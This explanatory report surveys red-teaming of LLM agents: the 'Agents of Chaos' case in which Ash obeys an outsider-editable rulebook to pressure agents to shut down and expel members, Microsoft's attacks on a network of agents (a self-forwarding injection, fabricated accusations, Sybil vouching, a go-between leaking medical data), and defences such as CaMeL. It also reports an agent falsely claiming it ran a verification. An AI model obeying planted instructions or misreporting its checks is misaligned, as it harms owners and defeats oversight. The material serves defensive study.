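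### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

Negev Taglicht, another of the researchers, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution", a set of rules for managing its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where Taglicht could change it at any time.

Taglicht later added invented holidays, each with its own rules. On one, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. On another, it could send professional emails without asking permission. Taglicht also added a list of banned members, with made-up reasons for each ban.

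These edits had no effect until Taglicht asked Ash to read the constitution and act on it. Ash refused about half the time. Taglicht then reworded the rule, sometimes using Ash's stated reasons for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case. The refusals gave Taglicht the kind of feedback that adaptive attackers use in laboratory tests. When Ash complied, it sent emails meant to make Flux shut down and removed several people from the server, including Natalie Shapira. The report includes no account of any agent shutting down.

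When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained the rules, although neither Taglicht nor the document had told it to. Taglicht would then have had a way to influence any agent that saved the link. Shapira and colleagues describe Ash's sharing of the link as extending the attacker's control to a second agent, Jarvis, but do not report that Jarvis followed any of the rules.

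### Why a saved link keeps its authority

Ash read the constitution before accepting it but saved only a link to it, and the text at that link could change. Later, Ash fetched whatever the page then contained and treated it as the document it had already accepted. Taglicht therefore had to get Ash to accept a harmless text only once. Ash could still object to new rules, and often did, but it judged them as changes to its own constitution rather than as a stranger's requests.

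Suppose an assistant has a note in its memory to follow the office travel rules on a certain web page. In March, the page tells staff to book economy tickets. In June, an outsider who can edit the page adds a rule that all itineraries must be sent to an outside email address. The note hasn't changed, so an owner who inspects the memory will find nothing new.

Memory also hides where a rule came from. In a later session, the agent no longer has the conversation in which an outsider proposed the document, only a note in its own file, perhaps beside notes about its owner's preferences. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* criticizes OpenClaw for storing web text, users' commands and the output of add-on programs in the same way, without trust levels or an expiry date. The company sells security products, but the criticism fits what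 happened to Ash.

The altered wiki page in OpenAI's *Model Spec* raises a similar problem, but in that example the user had chosen to rely on the wiki. Ash's owner had never adopted the constitution, so Ash was following a document that no principal had given any authority.

An agent could save a copy of the text instead of a link, and ask its owner before accepting a new version. This would prevent unnoticed changes, but if the rules were harmful from the start, the agent would still load them in every session. To prevent that, the software would need to record who proposed each rule and limit who could add one.

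Shapira argues that however capable a model becomes, an agent will still trust a document fetched from an address a user controls. This seems too strong, since Ash sometimes rejected the new rules because of their content. But even a better model could not tell from the text alone who had edited a document, and a harmful rule can look ordinary.

### Attacks that the agents resisted

The researchers also describe several attacks that failed. In one, a researcher asked Ash to publish an official-looking notice on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The notice contained encoded instructions for agents reading it to send their identifiers to an outside email address and post false warnings about data loss. Ash decoded the text, recognized its purpose and refused to publish it. In the Bankr theft, by contrast, Grok reportedly decoded an outsider's message and posted the result.

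The researcher then put the instructions in a picture, imitated configuration commands and added tags to claim special authority. Ash rejected these as well, across more than 14 variations. In some of the later attempts, the researcher asked for forbidden information, such as how to steal a car, so those attempts tested Ash's general refusals as well as its resistance to prompt injection.

Ash also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after Natalie Shapira described it as a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already revealed the contents of its mailbox, refused to alter the stored messages. The researcher argued that Jarvis's designers must have intended it to use its access to the files, but Jarvis replied that it would handle email only through the mail program's normal interface.

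Some attacks involving Ash succeeded and others failed, so the choice of model does not explain the difference. The failed attacks used encoded text, false tags or forgery, all familiar signs of an attack. The successful ones looked like routine tasks, such as finding a lost email or applying a community's rules. The attempts to misuse Datadog's and Cline's agents differed in the same way.

The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from comparing different requests, which also differed in how much harm they could do. The constitution case is more direct evidence, because Ash first refused Taglicht's request, then complied when Taglicht reworded it with the same aim.

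### Agents that warned one another

Doug and Mira had the same owner, Andy. Gabriele Sarti emailed both of them from a personal address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to believe it. They asked for confirmation on Discord, and when Andy's account replied that nothing had changed, they treated the question as settled.

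Shapira and colleagues point out that this check was circular, because an impostor controlling the Discord account would have given the same answer. The agents also took reassurance from each other's agreement, but both were relying on that one account, so two agents provided little more protection than one.

Refusing was still reasonable, since an email from an unfamiliar address is weak evidence against an account the agents had dealt with from the start. Sarti offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, and Doug rejected them because the sender had chosen the tests. But an owner who had really lost both accounts could not have regained the agents' trust this way. The owner could avoid this by agreeing on a separate means of proof in advance.

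In another case, Natalie Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later, Andy reminded both agents to deal with their email, and each posted a summary of its work in a shared channel. Nobody had told the agents to compare their experiences, but after reading Mira's summary, Doug warned that Shapira was following the same pattern with both of them, starting with questions about research and moving on to requests that would reveal how their files were organized. Mira asked Andy for guidance and announced that it would stop carrying out such requests from Shapira.

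Such warnings could be valuable because an attacker can send the same request to many agents, and one agent that recognizes it can alert the others. But the researchers found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied the next time. Ash's suspicion of the false owner also did not carry over to a new channel. Taglicht's link, by contrast, was in a memory file and remained available to later sessions.

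An agent that accepts warnings from its peers can also accept false ones. Natalie Shapira had emailed Ash a secret, a made-up password, and later asked it to delete the message. Another agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list, accusing it of deleting the password without authorization and of stealing credentials. The warning Ash sent its contacts about the invented emergency was also false. Doug's warning was more reliable because Doug had received the same request and could describe what it had seen, but Mira had no independent way to check it.

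### Examples, not rates

Shapira and colleagues set out to find examples of failure, not to measure how often failures occur. "Agents of Chaos" describes ten vulnerabilities and six cases of good behavior, but readers can't infer a failure rate of ten in sixteen because the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

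The study's results also can't be used to rank the two models. Ash appeared in half of the sixteen cases, and the report describes the false owner and the editable rulebook only for Ash, so the results don't show whether Doug or Mira would have resisted the same attacks.

The researchers published the Discord conversations and many of the agents' session logs, so readers can check individual cases. The details are sometimes less dramatic than the summaries. Northeastern University, where many of the researchers work, reported that agents could be manipulated "with very little effort" into actions as serious as erasing entire email servers. In the case the report describes, Ash deleted the email setup on its own machine, after much discussion, to get rid of the message containing the secret. The message remained on the email provider's server, where Ash's owner could read it.

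### What better settings would have prevented

The researchers acknowledge in the full report that their set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. OpenClaw's developers did not intend one agent to serve several people who might be hostile to each other, and advised against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent through services such as Discord. The researchers also removed restrictions on the agents' tools.

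OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. By this standard, Ash's disclosure of the email records was not a break-in, because Ash's owner had allowed Jannali to message it. The document describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". It advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent and then what it can do, and to assume the model can be manipulated.

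Guidance that OpenClaw published by May 2026 includes specific protections. By default, an unknown person who writes privately to an agent receives a code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves that person. The guidance also lists the option to recognize people by display name among its dangerous settings. Together with narrower permissions, these protections would have prevented much of what happened:

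| Failure | Settings that would have helped | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agents served people other than their owners | Accept messages only from the owner | An agent shared by a team would still serve every member |
| Ash accepted a false owner | Have the software check the account's ID | Someone could take over the real account |
| Ash acted on an edited rulebook | Accept messages only from the owner, and remove the power to expel members | A web page or email could introduce a similar link |

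Impersonation of the owner was the easiest failure to prevent. The sender's ID was already available, and ordinary software can reliably compare it with the owner's. Leaving the comparison to the model was riskier because the result depended on what else was in the conversation. OpenClaw recommends keeping a separate history for each person who messages an agent, so that the agent does not reveal one person's information to another. But with separate histories, the agent also has no record of warning signs from earlier conversations with other people, which makes a check outside the model more important.

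The rulebook is harder to guard against. Letting only approved people message Ash would have kept Taglicht from proposing it, but OpenClaw warns that anything an agent reads can contain hostile instructions, even if only its owner can message it. For example, an outsider might put a link to a set of rules in a document that the owner asks the agent to read. The study did not test this route, because Taglicht spoke to Ash directly.

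The default settings might not have required a person to approve harmful commands either. In the May guidance, OpenClaw assumes a single trusted owner and lets the agent run commands without approval. It presents this as a deliberate choice and leaves owners to add restrictions, much as ServiceNow left its customers to limit which agents could work together.

Stricter access also makes an assistant less useful. The agents in the study answered routine emails on their own, which they could not have done if they ignored everyone but their owners. Many people will want to share an agent with colleagues. By September 2026, OpenClaw supported group chats and shared use by teams whose members trust each other, but it still did not support shared use by people who might attack one another.

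Under OpenClaw's default settings in September, an agent running without a sandbox could read the conversations of every agent on the same installation, including those of other users. A team that shares an installation on these terms has to trust each member with everything the others have told their agents. Colleagues usually trust each other less than that. Members of a laboratory, for example, may trust each other to share files but not expect to read each other's mail.

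## Microsoft's network of more than 100 agents

The six assistants in "Agents of Chaos" dealt mostly with people, while researchers at Microsoft Research attacked a much larger group of agents that dealt mostly with one another. *Red-teaming a network of agents*, published on April 30, 2026, describes four ways an attacker used some of these agents to reach others, and some early signs of resistance.

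### The platform

More than 100 agents ran continuously on an internal Microsoft platform, each acting for a person. They used several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and had different instructions and memories. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without a request from its owner. The agents posted in a public forum, sent each other private messages, scheduled meetings, made payments and traded goods. By the time of the test, they had built up weeks of conversations.

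The platform had some basic protections. Agents voted each other's contributions up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited their use of tools.

The researchers played the attacker, mostly by sending ordinary messages. The setup they describe has no step where owners approve what their agents send.

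### A message that passed through six agents

The first attack began with one private message, framed as a game. It contained instructions for the receiving agent to send back its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group did this. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used more than 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the agents' owners.

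As in the Calabria experiment, each agent treated a peer's request as a task to carry out, but here the task included recruiting the next agent. The attacker did not have to write to the other five agents or know which ones the message would reach.

Two laboratory projects from 2024, Morris II and Prompt Infection, had already shown that planted instructions could copy themselves from one AI system to another. Morris II spread between email assistants. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Prompt Infection spread through messages between language models.

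Microsoft's account doesn't say how many times the researchers tried the attack, so the result doesn't show how often it succeeds. If each agent had an independent 80% chance of complying, all six would comply in about 26% of attempts (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A later Microsoft article, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* by Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), says that such messages passed through more than 100 agents. The original report is more credible because it describes the experiment in detail, and it puts six agents in the test group and more than 100 on the whole platform.

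The message also spread more slowly than a typical computer worm, because each agent forwarded it to only one other. If an agent passes an instruction to *m* others and each adopts it with probability *p*, it produces *mp* new carriers on average. The number of carriers grows only if *mp* is greater than 1. In Microsoft's test *m* was 1, so the message could reach only one new agent at a time, and a single refusal would have ended the chain. An instruction to forward the message to everyone in the directory could have spread much faster.

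Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used the same reasoning to study ideas that lead agents to pass them on. In one experiment, six coding agents shared a project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief and a drive to spread it. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread among the Claude Haiku agents too.

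Adoption was low when the first agent could message only one other, which then had to persuade the rest. In longer chains, agents often reworded the idea until little of the original remained, unless it included instructions to copy it exactly. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Their findings make it less likely that Microsoft's result would hold for every current model, although asking an agent to forward data differs from trying to change its beliefs.

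### A false accusation

In the second attack, the attacker persuaded one agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then got a few more agents to vote for the post and invent support for it. Other agents joined in, and the post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents made up further details, such as that the accused agent had been looking for ways to gain access.

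The size of the discussion was poor evidence that the accusation was true. The agent that made the post wrote 108 of the comments, more than a third, and the other 41 agents wrote fewer than five each on average. The agents also read each other's comments, so later comments could repeat earlier inventions instead of reporting anything new.

The voting system made this worse because votes made the post more visible, which attracted more comments and votes. One agent objected that the accusation had no real basis, and its objection received more downvotes than upvotes. Agents with low scores lose access to tools, so in a system like this an agent can lose that access for being right.

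The accusation appeared in the forum under the name of an agent with a good reputation, whose owner had neither written nor approved it. The attacker never posted there, and so risked that owner's reputation instead of their own.

### Three identities that vouched for one another

For the third attack, the researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the same target about an invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. The messages differed in wording and timing so that they would seem independent. Because the attacker controlled all three agents, the target could not get independent confirmation by checking the story with either of the others.

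One agent received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had messaged privately, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another disclosed its past interactions after following a checklist. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. This could do more lasting damage than a single disclosure, because the text would have the authority of the agent's standing instructions.

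Microsoft Research says many agents complied but doesn't give a rate. Some refused because they did not accept agreement among strangers as proof. One agent claimed to have completed the verification, but the platform's records showed it had not, so an owner could not rely on an agent's report of its own checks.

### Why checking with others can fail

Asking a second source is useful when that source could give a different answer. Suppose an honest agent wrongly confirms a false story 10% of the time. If three such agents make their mistakes independently, all three will confirm the story only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if one attacker controls all three, they will all confirm it whenever the attacker wants, so the second and third confirmations add no evidence.

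Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, proved a general version of this problem for computer networks. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as several. If a network accepts any new identity that *q* existing members vouch for, an attacker who controls *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of false ones. Raising *q* makes the attack harder to start, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can obtain enough identities.

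A network could instead make each identity prove that it has its own computing power. Douceur showed that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant could still pass as ten participants. The other solution is to have a trusted authority establish which identities belong to different people. Microsoft's attacker created three agents using only the platform's standard registration.

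A large number of agents can therefore represent far fewer people. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents, an average of about 88 agents per person. A system that treats each agent as a separate witness could count the same person dozens of times.

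Honest agents don't necessarily correct a false claim, even when they outnumber the attackers. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had groups of ten agents discuss questions such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. Any attackers in the group kept repeating the same wrong answer, and after every round the researchers privately asked each honest agent for its own answer. With no attacker, 0.6% of the honest agents ended with the wrong answer, compared with 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three.

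One persistent attacker thus caused most of the damage. Honest agents then seemed to spread the error. In groups with three attackers, an honest agent that had not yet adopted the wrong answer had a 9% chance of adopting it in a given round if no other honest agent had done so, and a 66% chance if at least five had. Harder questions may explain some of this difference, since they would make all the agents more likely to switch.

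### Requests that lost their origin

In the fourth attack, the attacker obtained one person's private information without directly contacting that person's agent. The attacker told another agent, the go-between, that its job was to help the target agent settle in, and asked it to report what it learned. Over five messages, the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact to the go-between, which passed the information to the attacker.

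The go-between wrote its own friendly questions instead of forwarding the attacker's message, so a search for the attacker's wording would have found nothing. The questions were longer and more convincing than the original instruction and did not mention the attacker, so the target received a plausible request from a real peer.

One owner lost private information, and another owner's agent collected it for a stranger. In related cases, agents forwarded fake security alerts to their owners, so the attacker also reached people without contacting them directly.

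Microsoft's researchers could reconstruct the path because they could examine messages across the whole platform. Neither agent could do this alone, because the target had not seen the attacker's request. Microsoft Research recommends recording which agents told each other what and limiting how many times agents can pass a message on. Such a limit would have shortened the chain through six agents. It would be harder to apply to the go-between, because software would have to recognize that the go-between's new questions carried out an earlier request.

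### Early signs of resistance

A few agents became more cautious during the test, although nobody had told them to look for attacks. One had only a general instruction to protect its owner's private data, but it began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used similar language when refusing attacks that had worked before, and some newcomers adopted the principles before anyone attacked them.

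This is a larger version of Doug's warning to Mira in "Agents of Chaos". However, Microsoft Research gives no success rates from before and after the post, and it had no similar network without the post for comparison. The agents may have become more cautious partly because they had already seen the attacks.

The warnings also spread through the forum the same way the false accusation did, through popular posts that other agents repeated. Owners can protect their agents more directly by warning them in advance. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in the system prompt almost completely stopped the self-spreading ideas they tested, although an attacker who knew about the warning might find a way around it.

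### A model of how opinions spread

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, asked when one attacker can change the opinion of a whole group. They used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people influence each other. An opinion in this model can be the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to a certain answer. In each round, agent *i* updates its opinion as follows:

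*b*ᵢ(*t*+1) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)

The three terms represent the agent's original belief *s*ᵢ, its current opinion *b*ᵢ(*t*) and the current opinions of its neighbors, the agents whose messages it reads. The stubbornness γᵢ is the weight on the original belief. Of the remaining weight, a share αᵢ goes to the agent's current opinion and 1 − αᵢ to its neighbors' opinions. The numbers *w*ᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, are the relative weights of each neighbor's opinion.

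Suppose an attacker's opinion always stays at 1, and one honest agent starts at 0 and hears only from the attacker. Since *s* = 0 and the attacker gets all of the agent's attention, the equation becomes

*b*(*t*+1) = (1 − γ)α*b*(*t*) + (1 − γ)(1 − α).

With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the agent's opinion rises to 0.45 after one round, 0.65 after two and 0.74 after three. The increases keep shrinking until the opinion no longer changes. Setting *b*(*t*+1) equal to *b*(*t*) gives the value at which it settles, which Abedini and colleagues call ψ:

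ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − γ)α]

| Stubbornness γ | Final opinion when α = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |

An agent with no stubbornness eventually adopts the attacker's opinion completely. Giving the attacker less weight in each round only delays this. Even a little stubbornness prevents complete agreement, but it also makes the agent harder to correct. If an honest agent with γ = 0.5 were wrong and its neighbor right, the agent would move only a third of the way toward the truth.

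In the model, an attacker can also gain influence by creating false identities. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.1 divides its attention equally among one attacker and three honest peers whose opinions stay at 0. The agent's opinion settles at 0.82 × 1/4, or about 0.20. If the attacker registers two more identities, it controls half of the agent's neighbors, and the agent's opinion settles at about 0.41, which doubles the attacker's influence without a better argument.

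An attacker's influence also depends on its position in the network. In one example, a group has five honest agents, with γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, and one attacker. When the attacker is at the center of a star and the others hear only from it, the group's average opinion settles at 0.85. When everyone hears from everyone and the attacker gets a fifth of each agent's attention, the average is 0.56. When the attacker is at the edge of a star and gets a fifth of the central agent's attention, the average is 0.42. An orchestrator that relays all messages between its subagents is at the center of a star, so an attacker would gain most by controlling it.

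Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with six language models, using multiple-choice questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. They told one agent, the attacker, to defend a wrong answer over ten rounds of discussion. In groups of six, agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 65% of the time when the attacker was at the center, 33% when all the agents were connected to one another, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge. These figures count only questions that the honest agents all answered correctly without an attacker.

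The equation also accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the opinions that agents reported from round to round, depending on the model and the type of question. When the researchers fitted it to the first seven rounds and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77% to 97%.

Adding honest agents generally reduced the attacker's success in these tests, as the model predicts. Huang, Zou and colleagues found much less benefit. One attacker misled 39.3% of the honest agents in a group of ten, compared with 45.6% when paired with a single honest agent, and the difference could be due to chance. The results may be compatible if the agents in that study had very little stubbornness, because adding easily persuaded agents does little to resist an attacker. Knowing more facts doesn't necessarily make an agent stubborn. Two models in that study each knew 85% of the answers to one set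 of questions before the discussion, but three attackers got one model to abandon 25% of what it knew and the other 80%.

A system can also tell agents to give less weight to peers that have often been wrong. Abedini and colleagues scored each agent on ten warm-up questions and showed the scores to the others. This lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5 mini from 19% to 2% against an attacker that always gave wrong answers. But an attacker that earned a high score by answering the warm-up questions correctly, then switched to wrong answers, succeeded 83% of the time. Updating the scores during the later questions reduced this to 35%, which was still worse than having no scores.

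### What the model leaves out

The equation has no term for a language model's bias on a topic, which may differ from the opinion researchers assign it at the start. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) added a constant pull toward a view that depended on the model and the topic, which reduced the error in predicting average opinions by up to 88%.

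Agents can also become more confident than the equation allows. The equation makes each new opinion a weighted average of earlier ones, so no agent should become more confident than the most confident agent was at the start. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found that agents' confidence in the correct diagnosis sometimes rose above that limit, especially with Llama-3.1-70B. They tested only three agents at a time, using older open-weight models.

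Agents also may not say in a discussion what they would answer in private. With three attackers present, the honest agents in the study by Huang, Zou and colleagues privately gave the wrong answer after 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Many changed the subject or hedged, so a person watching the discussion would underestimate how many agents the attackers had misled. Even agents that still knew the right answer openly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns.

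For an agent with tools, the largest omission is how an opinion leads to an action. An opinion of 0.33 that an audit is genuine may be harmless if the agent discloses data only when it is nearly certain, but the attacker gets the data if the agent considers a one-in-three chance enough to cooperate.

An agent can also act without believing a false statement about the world. Microsoft's chain through six agents worked much like prompt injection, which Abedini and colleagues deliberately excluded from their study. The agents in the chain only had to treat a peer's request as something they should do.

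## CaMeL, human approval and agent identity as defences

Hierarchy training and filters for planted text aim to stop outsiders from fooling a model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), assumes that outsiders will sometimes succeed and surrounds the model with ordinary software that limits what it can do when fooled. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as the first defense against prompt injection to claim strong guarantees.

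### How CaMeL would pay an invoice

CaMeL builds on the design Willison proposed in 2023, which divides an assistant's work between two models. The planner can use tools but is never given outside text, which goes to a reader that has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan, tracks where every value came from and checks each action against a policy.

Suppose an owner writes, "Pay the plumber's latest invoice, which is in my email."

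1. The planner receives this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the email without showing it to the planner.
3. The reader receives the email and returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter records that both values came from an outsider's email. Anything the program calculates from them carries the same record.
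5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the payment policy. The policy might allow payments to accounts the owner has saved and require the owner's approval for any other account.

If the email contains a hidden request to forward the whole mailbox, the reader may try to obey it, but it has no tool for forwarding mail. The planner finished the program before the interpreter opened the email, so the hidden text cannot add a forwarding step.

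A false account number is more dangerous, because the owner did ask for a payment. Hidden text might get the reader to return the wrong number, or a fraudster might print it on a convincing invoice. The program would then run as planned and pay the fraudster. Willison's 2023 design had this weakness, which is why CaMeL also tracks provenance. The interpreter records that the account number came only from the email, so the policy can stop the payment. A good policy would also limit the amount, since a genuine supplier can overcharge.

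The danger can outlast a single task. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. Their system saves the account number with a record of where it came from, and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of what it saved. In "Agents of Chaos", Ash's memory file held a link to an outsider's rulebook but no record of where the link came from, so Ash later treated the rules as its own.

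### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent with no defense. Other teams that have since run CaMeL confirm that it stops nearly all the benchmark's attacks, but in their tests it completed far fewer tasks.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested it on GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, with CaMeL's policies switched on and off, using only AgentDojo's banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) gives results for all four types of AgentDojo task.

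| Test | Defense | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | None | 2,322 of 13,935 (16.7%) | 59.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | CaMeL | 20 of 13,935 (0.1%) | 24.9% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL without policies | 5 of 622 (0.8%) | 68.8% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL with policies | 0 of 588 | 37.5% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |

CaMeL lowers task completion partly because the model must write its whole plan in advance as a working program, which some small models cannot do reliably. With Granite-4.2-8B, CaMeL had no usable program in 68% of runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, with no policies in force. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest,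 GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The policies further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, and a better model may not recover this loss. In the banking tests, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 both fell to 18 of 48 tasks once the policies were on. Many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a strict policy blocks honest bills as well as fraudulent ones. Similarly, Girrens and Wang's own system completed 53% of AgentDojo's tasks without its checks and 29% with them. In real use, the owner could approve some of the blocked actions, so these tests may overstate the loss.

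CaMeL is also slower and uses more tokens. On 200 AgentDojo tasks, *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without it. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, CaMeL used about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent.

Most of these researchers were presenting rival systems and had little reason to get the best possible results from CaMeL. This and the different models may explain some of the gap between their results and the original 77%. All the figures come from benchmarks, not from products in use.

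Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, which replaces the policies with a simple rule. An agent may send money or messages only to recipients the user specified exactly in the request, and must otherwise ask the user. For the plumber's invoice, the agent would ask about the account number, because the owner never gave one. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite. It completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as CaMeL, and used less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens.

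### What can still go wrong

CaMeL does not check whether outside information is true, so it does not stop attacks by content. It would record that the false kettle review came from a website, but it would record the same thing about an honest review.

False information can also determine which part of a plan the agent carries out. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice at once if it is overdue and otherwise schedule the payment for Friday. A fraudster who changes the due date can choose between these two options but cannot add a third.

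In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this "branch steering". They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a plan needs about 40 branches to cover what might appear. In one test, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice sent the agent to an attacker's website. The agent was still following its plan, which included closing cookie notices. The researchers tried two defences, checking the page's code and consulting a second model, but their attacks got past both.

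Writing a plan in advance is also harder for these agents. The researchers tested the protected version on 109 tasks that an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. It solved 28% of them with one plan, and 57% when they counted the best of five plans.

In some requests, the steps depend on outside text, as when an owner says, "Do what the accountant's email asks." The planner cannot see the email, so it cannot plan those steps in advance. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL without policies, the planner answered a similar request about a file with a program that could use any tool the file called for. This gave the file's author the control that CaMeL is supposed to withhold, and two attacks succeeded.

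Garby and colleagues' own system lets a plan mark particular outside information as trusted. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both cases the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file. CaMeL's designers say their system is not meant to prevent such cases. The user has chosen to let the file's contents determine what the agent does, and the software cannot check whether those contents are still what the user expects.

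The guarantee against misuse of planned steps depends on the quality of the policies. If an owner allows any payment under $500 without a check, a fraudster can send an invoice for $480. Girrens and Wang point out that someone has to write a correct and complete policy for each tool. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

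The tracking can also miss leaks of private data. Suppose a program sets a note to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the account balance is below $10,000. If the balance is higher, the program skips the change and CaMeL never marks the note as private, even though the note reveals that the balance is at least $10,000. Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL's interpreter, along with a leak through the software that retries failed plans. They used computer-checked proofs to rule out this kind of mistake in their own system.

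### Several agents, each with CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team of agents can be unsafe even if every member runs CaMeL. They asked an orchestrator running on GPT-5.2 to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted request to also email the information to an outside address. A third agent sent the messages.

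The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the orchestrator copied the summary into its instruction to the third agent. That agent's planner treats everything in the instruction as its user's request, so it planned two steps, a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker. Each copy of CaMeL worked as intended, but the record of where the text came from was lost when the text passed between agents. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

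Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. Only the instruction reaches the receiving agent's planner, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. Each value keeps a record of where it came from. In the earlier example, where a bookkeeping agent sends a payments agent the message "pay invoice 4471 today", the invoice number would arrive as a value marked as coming from an email, and the payments agent's policy could then require a check.

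The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against separate copies of CaMeL used boundary laundering. None of the benchmark's fixed attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defense, so they can't show whether it benefits from one. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate copies of CaMeL.

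The method requires every agent to use the same kind of interpreter, and it applies only when agents form a hierarchy in which each takes orders from the one above. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave networks of equals, such as Microsoft's forum of more than 100 agents, for future work. The method could have protected Grok's wallet only if xAI and Bankr had both adopted it.

### What a signature and a token can prove

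Agents from different companies can sign their messages, which proves who sent them and that nobody altered them on the way. But a valid signature on the bookkeeping agent's message does not show that the finance director, or any other principal, approved the payment.

According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, to work on rules for agents' identities and permissions. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on how agents prove their identity.

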